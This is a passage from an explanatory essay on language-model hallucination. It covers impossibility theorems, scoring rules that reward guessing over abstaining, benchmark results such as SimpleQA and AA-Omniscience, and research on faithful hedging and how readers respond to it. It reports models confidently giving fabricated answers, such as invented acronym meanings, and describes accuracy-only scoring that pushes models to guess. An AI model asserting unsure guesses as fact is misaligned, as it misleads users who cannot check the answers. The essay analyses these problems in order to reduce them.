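Kalavasis and colleagues prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable for most lists. For these lists, no generator in a broad class that includes next-word predictors can converge, from training examples drawn at random, on output that is both always valid and complete. Suppose, for example, that the target is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and that 57 has not appeared after a million examples. It may be the excluded number, or it may just be rare. A generator that includes 57 risks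 an invalid output, and one that leaves it out risks missing part of the target. More examples might show whether 57 belongs, but there will always be some other number that hasn't appeared yet.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a fixed rate of invalid output, which makes the conflict between validity and breadth a matter of degree. For every combination of error rate and breadth, it constructs a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve that combination but no stricter one. It is still an open question when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

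This impossibility also disappears if the algorithm receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. It can then achieve validity and breadth together for every countable list. In the toy case, a single label marking 57 as wrong would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training plays this role. The result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee this for any actual chatbot, because the theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, while feedback in practice covers only a sample of the possible errors.

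### From "inevitable" to "must be managed"

Many papers treat these theorems as settling what to do. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the theorems of Xu's group and infers that the safety boundaries of language models urgently need to be regulated. Banerjee's group says in its title that we need to live with hallucinations. Mohsin and colleagues conclude from the existence of infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". These inferences conflate three claims: that some error exists, that errors are frequent, and that a particular system will err in use.

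The diagonal and halting arguments establish the first claim for a system that has to answer every question, but not for one that may decline. OpenAI's 2025 paper gives a simple counterexample, a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know". As long as the database is right, this program never states a falsehood. It would make a very limited chatbot, and a model that abstains more selectively will still lose some good answers, but these drawbacks do not make eliminating errors impossible.

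A language model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer, because those questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from the 21st onwards gives a wrong answer less than once in a million queries on average. Suzuki and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of hallucination can be arbitrarily close to zero, even though the set of questions that produce errors stays infinite. Their result requires enough training data of good enough quality, a suitable training method, and prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They compare this to information theory, where engineers routinely neglect errors of vanishing probability. They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble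 in practice are due to the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

I find this persuasive as a reply to the diagonal argument, but "enough" data may be an enormous amount.

The theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth. In the worst case, a model must therefore have seen a question before it can answer it, and there are more than $10^{71}$ strings of 50 characters made from 26 letters and a space. The data falls short for facts that appear in it only once. For those facts, the statistical bound is the better guide, and it supports the claim that pretrained models make frequent errors when they neither abstain nor look anything up.

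The third claim can be true even when the second is false. A system that averages one error per million answers, and gives a million answers a day, has a 63% chance of making an error on any given day and is almost certain to make one within a week. Its operator would be wise to plan for errors because of the measured error rate and the number of answers, whether or not any theorem proves that errors are inevitable. The theorems don't give the error rate of a finished system, because that rate depends on which questions people ask, when the system abstains and what it can look up.

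## Answering factual questions from memory: guess or abstain

When a model answers from memory, training has already determined which questions it can answer correctly, so its error rate depends mainly on when it abstains. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and the DeepSeek model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and "I don't know" would have been a better reply.

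These errors are easy to define because the question has a right answer and no supplied document might contradict it. They are hard for users to catch because people mostly ask such questions when they don't know the answer. Some errors, such as a made-up acronym, may do no harm, but others, such as a made-up weight limit for a lift, could lead to an injury.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

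SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grading program marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's explainer compares two of the company's models on the test, using figures from the GPT-5 system card, which reports OpenAI's tests of that model.

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
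|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older model has higher accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

Kalai and colleagues generalize their birthday example to prove that a model scored on accuracy should never abstain, however unsure it is. If the list of plausible answers is finite and one of them is right, at least one has a nonzero chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

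Most influential tests use this kind of scoring. The same group examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards (public rankings of models). Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and the credit is small. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, which is probably where "I don't know" would fall, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

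These scores affect a model's public ranking, and developers also use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. A technique that reduces wrong answers but also lowers accuracy therefore appears to make the model worse. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests and doubt that another specialist hallucination test would help much.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. This helps, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model gave 0% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be zero if all the answers were wrong and the worst possible if they were all right.

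### How sure a model should be before it answers

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this ranking is vague. It doesn't settle whether a model that is 60% sure of a date should give it.

An error penalty settles the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

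$$p - (1-p)L.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

When the penalty $L$ is zero, the threshold is also zero and the model should always guess. With $L = 1$ it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, with $L = 3$ more than 75%, and with $L = 9$ more than 90%. The Model Spec's ranking holds for every positive $L$, so it is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

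Giving partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. Let $t = L/(1+L)$, and suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns these into 1, 0 and $-L$. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the partial-credit version because it is easier to understand. If an abstention earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

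Neither version is new. Exams for people have long used negative marking, and Kalai and colleagues trace the idea in pattern recognition to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

No finite penalty eliminates errors. With $L = 9$, a model that is 95% sure should answer, and if its confidence is accurate, it will be wrong on one in twenty such questions. Only a threshold of 100% would rule out errors, and few answers could meet it. The penalty sets how many errors are worth accepting to get the right answers that come with them.

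The right penalty depends on the situation as well as the question. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which may not matter in casual conversation but is critical when a hospital uses it to match a patient to a treatment. A single penalty for all questions can't reflect this difference. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) used a net score with $L = 1$, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than plain accuracy but not appropriate everywhere.

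### Telling the model how errors will count

Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a test question that includes the grading rule for errors and abstentions. The same question can appear with several penalties for errors. The instruction to the model is to make its best guess when the penalty is zero, and to answer only if it is very likely to be right when the penalty is high.

The zero-penalty version was tried on the two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's higher score on the ordinary test came from more guessing, not greater knowledge.

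The extra guesses raised GPT-5-mini's right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, so only about 9% of the added answers were right. When it was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right, and it abstained mainly on questions it had little chance of getting right.

The main experiment used four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise it returned "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues chose this consistency check because it is a simple way to reduce hallucination, though they note that other methods can be more effective or more efficient. They wanted to know which ways of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check.

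In the table, each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score at $L = 1$, no rubric stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at $L = 1$, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
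| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. But it removes far more wrong answers than right ones. The share of wrong answers is the gap between the first two score columns, because at $L = 1$ the score is right answers minus wrong ones. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%, while right answers fell by only 7 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell by 19 points and right answers by 10.

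The check loses a smaller share of right answers than the simulation by Yona's group, which lost about half of them to reach a 5% error rate. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave after the check were wrong, far more than the 5% in the simulation.

With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero needs care because the procedure there was different. A model told to guess gains nothing by abstaining, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of checking for consistency. The last column shows the effect of the original check more directly. Most of the benefit at $L = 1$ comes from penalising errors at all, since the check also helped every model when the penalty was applied without telling the model.

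Stating the rubric gives the model a chance to adjust. At $L = 1$, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the penalty, even without the check, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. In all but one case, models abstained more as the stated threshold went up.

The four models didn't abstain enough. At $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, all of them scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at penalty $L$ means that fewer than $L/(1+L)$ of the attempted answers were right. At $L = 3$, the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, but fewer than 75% of their answers were right. A well-calibrated model that followed the instruction would have been above 75%, because it would have answered only when its chance of being right was higher than that.

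The experiment therefore shows only that open rubrics would reward a developer for adopting one particular safeguard, a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest. It involved no training on open rubrics, so it doesn't show how far hallucinations would fall if the whole industry changed its scoring. It also used default settings and wasn't designed as a controlled comparison of the four models.

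Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. The model has to infer the stakes, and a test that always states them doesn't measure whether it can. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with penalties that vary with context but aren't stated could measure this, although someone would still have to decide how bad each error is. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than an unqualified answer or a refusal.

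Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark launch announcement from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, argues that a model should never make up factual information, but that a coding attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to check whether it works, while someone who asks when an event happened has no equivalent test.

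### Knowledge and caution in current models

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of hard factual questions with a fixed penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models can often search the web now, but Artificial Analysis argues that they still need to recall facts well to know what to search for. A model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means "Model Context Protocol" will look up the wrong thing. In the launch paper, *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) criticize most benchmarks for rewarding guesses, much as Kalai's group does.

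When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored slightly above zero. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, corrects ambiguous ones and adds new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because its questions are harder, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

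The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not correct, a total that includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If $a$ is accuracy and $h$ is the hallucination rate, then

$$\text{share of questions answered wrongly} = h(1-a), \qquad \text{net score} = a - h(1-a).$$

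The rate thus measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a correct one, not how often a user will get a false answer.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, but journalists have confused it with the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item about the original version of the benchmark, defines it as the latter. Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so under that definition its right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. It actually gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of the total. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Voss also puts the model among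 those that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so false answers make up at most 2.3% of the total.

The distinction matters a great deal for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads version 1.1 as of December 2026 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer. It therefore gives a false answer to about 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Much of the gap between this rate and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% comes from how few questions Fable 5.2 fails to get right.

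That 4% is for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting, which limits how much the model reasons before answering. At the high setting, Carbon has 58% accuracy, an 11% hallucination rate and a net score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, has 48% accuracy, a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 46. The table extends these results to higher penalties.

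| Model | Right | Wrong | $L = 1$ | $L = 3$ | $L = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead when an error costs as much as a right answer gains. Carbon catches up at the penalty where

$$79 - 12L = 58 - 4.6L,$$

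which gives $L \approx 2.8$, or a confidence threshold of about 74%. Rounding in the published figures means the true value could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.2. At $L = 3$ the three models are too close to separate. At $L = 9$ Argon is the best of them, and Fable 5.2 would do worse than a program that declined everything.

The 74% also follows from the additional answers. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers than Carbon and about 7.4 more wrong ones, so about 74% of the extra answers are right. They are worth having only if the user can tolerate a source that is right 74% of the time.

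The comparison assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. That is probably unfair to Fable 5.2, which might well abstain more often if the prompt specified a 9-point penalty for errors, as models in the SimpleQA experiment generally did. A model as knowledgeable as Fable 5.2 that could also withhold most of its wrong answers would beat all three at every penalty. For now, a buyer who can't adjust a model's caution has to choose based on how much harm an error would do. A pub quiz app should use Fable 5.2. A service where one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right ones do good would be better off with Argon, even though Argon answers barely half as many questions.

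Results on the older version of the test show how far developers can shift this balance. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of its questions correctly and about 40% wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon, Google's newer model, scored 50% accuracy with a 15% hallucination rate on the same version, so it answered about 7.5% of all questions wrongly. Per hundred questions, Argon gave 4 fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and about 33 fewer wrong ones. Its net score of 42 was almost level with the 43 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had 63% accuracy but a 51% hallucination rate.

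This is good evidence that language models don't have to give false answers at a high rate, at least to short questions. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better judgment about when to abstain, because Argon may also be able to answer more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, and may abstain more often on questions it could answer. The scores also don't show why Google's model changed, although a public ranking that penalises errors is the sort of incentive Kalai's group had called for.

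A small model can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B's rate on version 1.1 is 8%, the third lowest after the two Google models. OpenAI had argued that it may be easier for small models to identify questions they can't answer. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. However, a model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question, which makes it of little use.

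Artificial Analysis now includes both qualities in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index combines nine benchmarks, giving AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. This partly makes the change to headline scores that Kalai and colleagues want.

But if non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model can lower its index score by giving a right answer. Suppose Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a correct reply. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its 12 wrong answers would now be out of 20 failures (wrong answers and abstentions) instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, which would subtract about 0.14 points. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always adds a point.

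### Errors on easy questions

The threshold rule covers questions a model is unsure about, but models also make mistakes on questions they can usually answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind technical paper from November, tests how consistently models handle tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics or following an instruction exactly.

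The test has 544 prompts, arranged in families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on them several times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and 100% when one success in repeated tries was enough. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and all the versions in a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. Among the weakest models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was as large as 80 percentage points.

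These figures overstate how often a leading model fails on an ordinary easy question. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would look absurd to a person. Most of the failures also have little to do with memory, since visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. So the exam isn't evidence that current models often forget simple facts.

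A model that is right 97% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are wrong should answer every question even when $L = 9$, so abstention won't prevent its 3 errors in every 100 questions. Asking again is more promising, because the best models' errors vary between attempts and wordings, and a system that compares two answers could catch many of them. This requires a second run and withholds some right answers, and it won't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

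## Stating doubt in place of abstaining

The more often a model is uncertain about answers that are right, the more of them it loses by abstaining. Yona and colleagues think current models are often uncertain about right answers. They argue that models have improved on short factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing facts they have learned from those they haven't. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate their true answers perfectly from their false ones. A developer who insists on no errors would then have to throw away many good answers, so Yona and colleagues would rather have the model hedge.

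### What it costs to withhold wrong answers

A perfectly calibrated model that is 60% sure of every answer gets 40 in every 100 questions wrong. To cut those errors to 10, a developer would have to withhold three quarters of the model's answers at random, which would leave only 15 of the 60 right ones. A second model that is 100% sure of the same 60 answers and 0% sure of the rest is equally well calibrated, but it could withhold all 40 errors without losing any right answers.

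Researchers measure this difference with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random. The AUROC is the chance that the model was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

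The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores 1.

Real models fall somewhere in between, and Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers such a model would lose by abstaining to avoid errors. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them right, and gave the right ones higher confidence on average, with an overlap modelled on published results. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any loss would come from the overlap alone. The AUROC was 0.71. When they raised the confidence needed for an answer until only 5% of all questions received a wrong one, the simulated model also discarded 52% of its right answers. The table converts this result to 100 questions and adds the losses they give for higher AUROCs.

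| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | none |
| AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | about 28% |
| AUROC 0.95 or above | over 71 | 5 | under 24 | under 5% |

The model with an AUROC of 0.71 withholds half its right answers and still gets 5 of the remaining 41 answers wrong, or about one in eight.

These losses are all simulated. The evidence that real models have AUROCs in this region comes from published tests, and the models Yona and colleagues name are now old. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. In one study, the average over 30 model-task pairings was 0.79. Yona and colleagues describe 0.71 as consistent with the average in the literature, but it is near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they report, so 52% is a pessimistic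 estimate even for these older models.

The AUROC alone also doesn't determine how many right answers a model loses when it cuts its errors. Suppose 42% of a model's wrong answers get lower confidence than every right answer, and the rest are indistinguishable from right ones. The AUROC is 0.71, and the model can cut its errors from 25% to 15% by dropping its least confident answers, without losing any right ones. Now suppose 42% of the right answers get higher confidence than every wrong answer, and the rest are indistinguishable from wrong ones. The AUROC is still 0.71, but the same cut in errors removes 23% of the right answers. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against lost answers.

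They also cite failed attempts to do better. Probes, small classifiers meant to detect signs of truth in a model's internal activity, often generalise poorly to new material. One group trained models to report their deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training didn't carry over to hallucinations, perhaps because the models had no internal sign of the error. Some models hallucinate more when they reason for longer. These results fit the conjecture, but the failure of current methods is weak evidence that no method could work.

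### One answer under three policies

Yona and colleagues quote obscure questions, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Suppose a model names the same station in 60 of 100 attempts and various others in the rest. Suppose it is also well calibrated, so 60% of its answers at this level of confidence are right.

If the model's policy is to assert, it names a station without qualification, and the user can't distinguish this answer from one the model would give every time. Over 100 such questions, the user gets 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, all in the same tone. If the policy is to abstain, the user gets none of these answers. If the policy is to hedge, the model writes something like "I think it was this station, but I'm not certain", and the user gets the same 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, each with a warning.

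The hedge lets the user decide how much confidence is enough, though it doesn't remove any errors. A model that only asserts or abstains makes that decision for the user. Acting on an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worthwhile only if an error would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, since $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Someone playing a quiz can use the answer, while a television historian can treat it as a lead and look up the old listings.

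Hedging shifts part of the burden to the reader, who has to check the answer or accept the risk, so Yona and colleagues go too far when they write that the trade-off between trust and usefulness "dissolves" once hedging is an option. For a reader who can do neither, a hedged answer is no more useful than "I don't know", and it is worse if they act on it anyway.

### Whether a model can report its own confidence

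Faithful uncertainty requires a model's wording to match its tendency to repeat the answer. Yona and colleagues consider this feasible because the model's parameters already determine that tendency, whereas perfect truthfulness requires the output to match the world, which the model may have no means of checking. If the model's confidence in the station is 60%, it has to detect this and choose words to match, whether or not the station is correct. An outside program can already estimate the confidence by asking the question many times, so the difficult part is getting the model to express it in a single reply.

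To measure success, take an assertion $A$ in the model's reply, ask the same question $k$ more times, and let $m$ be the number of new replies that contradict $A$. The model's internal confidence in $A$ is

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{m}{k}.$$

The decisiveness of an assertion $A$, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability a reader would assign to $A$ based on its wording. Researchers usually have another language model estimate this. The faithfulness of a reply is 1 minus the average of $|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$ over its assertions. If $\text{conf}(A)$ is 0.6, naming the television station without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and gives a faithfulness of 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 60% gives a faithfulness of 1.

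A model's overall score gives equal weight to faithfulness at each level of confidence, because otherwise a model that was nearly always confident could score well without ever hedging. A score of 0.5 means the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Training can raise this score. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had three open models answer thousands of trivia questions ten times each. For each answer, they measured the share of the model's other answers that were compatible with it and added a matching hedge, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" for over 90%. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers. The largest model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, whereas just asking the original model to hedge gave 0.58. The gain carried over to two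 other question sets, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The training changes the confidence labels on a model's answers but leaves the answers largely unchanged, which can produce strange replies. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model wrote that the director was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley and offered no better candidate.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu, Yona and colleagues (2026) had a model attach a confidence number to each sentence and rewarded it when the number matched the model's consistency over repeated answers. Among the replies with a closer match, the training gave extra weight to those where the model had also correctly judged how close the match was. A second model then turned the numbers into ordinary hedges.

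The method raised the faithfulness of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.60 to 0.84, and of a similar Qwen model from 0.54 to 0.83. Turning the numbers into words barely lowered faithfulness. The training used only 2,000 trivia questions, but the improvement held across ten tasks, including mathematics. GPT-5 scored 0.61 on the same tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts from *MetaFaith* (2025), a method for eliciting honest hedges. These scores use a modified scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.78 above. When the group applied Eikema's method to the same Llama and Qwen models, they scored 0.66 and 0.67.

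These results are good evidence that developers can train small models to hedge faithfully. However, a faithful hedge only helps a reader as far as the model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are right. The trained Llama model got 41% of its answers right, and its internal confidence had a Brier score of 0.26. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Giving every answer a confidence of 41% would have scored 0.24, so the confidence that the model's hedges matched was, by this measure, less accurate than a constant figure. The Qwen model did better, scoring 0.19 compared with about 0.25 for a constant figure.

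Internal confidence is also hard to measure in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated the confidence of each step from the model's internal activity, from the probabilities of its words, and from repeated sampling. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method. Part of the difference may come from how each method scales its scores, but the methods also gave different results for how faithful the same text was. Training a model to reason didn't by itself make its wording more faithful. Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty a "fully observable" problem, which seems optimistic given that researchers don't agree on how to measure internal confidence.

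A model might also learn hedging as a style, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Yona and colleagues regard this as a fundamental risk and call for tests of whether hedges depend on the model's internal state. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use each hedge consistently, a less demanding standard because the usage need not match people's. They calculated the average internal confidence behind phrases such as "I think" for 13 models on 11 datasets.

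The average confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedging phrases predicted its confidence on similar questions with a typical error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on other kinds of task. A user who has learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in history answers can't assume it means the same in law. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had similar levels of confidence behind them, and their ranking by confidence changed a good deal between tasks. The researchers prompted these models to hedge but hadn't trained them to do it faithfully, so the results don't set a limit on what training could achieve.

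Even perfectly faithful hedging doesn't help with what Yona and colleagues call honest mistakes, which a model repeats every time. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley deliberately produced confident mistakes in a puzzle task where an AI has to pick the piece that a person describes. Adding pieces that resembled the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model often switched to a look-alike and was almost as confident in it as it had been in the right piece.

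### What readers do with a hedge

Users may prefer confident answers, and this may be partly why post-training produces them. Yona and colleagues reply that they don't propose hedging in creative work, and that a hedge can be as small as a flag on one date or one line of code. But users who accept hedges may still not make better decisions with them.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and decided whether to accept the AI's moves. Of those moves, 36% were right. The table covers the groups that couldn't see the board.

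| Message from the AI | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

For the third group, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No real system could do this, but the result shows that people respond sensibly to well-placed hedges. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made readers reject many right moves as well. The gap between how often readers accepted right moves and wrong moves was 21.5 percentage points with the description alone and 10 with these hedges added.

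The experiment shows that uninformative hedges can do harm. On the moves in this study, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, so it was no better than chance at picking out errors. The experiment doesn't show how faithful uncertainty would work with an AUROC of 0.8. The participants also judged recorded moves and didn't work with the AI themselves.

Uncertainty displays had mixed effects on medical questions too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the argument, and some shading on individual words. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for each step led them to check less for themselves through web searches or links. None of the displays reliably improved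 accuracy. The researchers deliberately kept the model's own scores, including overconfident ones, so this was another test of a weak signal.

First-person wording may work better than scores and shading. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions. Villavicencio and colleagues report the same result from a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others, in which the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Poelitz and colleagues, however, say that hedging in the 2024 experiment made people less likely to accept suggestions in general, without improving accuracy.

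Readers also differ substantially in how strong they take the same hedge to be, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). A model that writes "likely" to mean 60% can therefore be accurate for the average reader and mislead many others. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between how reliable a model's confidence is and how reliable people's confidence in its answers is.

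Abstaining may have an advantage over stating doubt, because it gives the reader no answer to adopt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without access to AI advice suspended judgment about 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. People who could ask an AI suspended judgment far less often, although they were equally free to decline to answer. If hedged advice has the same effect, some users will adopt a model's tentative guess as a firm answer.

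### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Some researchers think models contain a usable signal of truth that better methods will extract. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that training on a thousand graded answers was enough to produce uncertainty estimates that beat the baseline methods and generalised well. Yona and colleagues think the search for such methods is worthwhile but doubt that a single signal covers the whole range of obscure facts.

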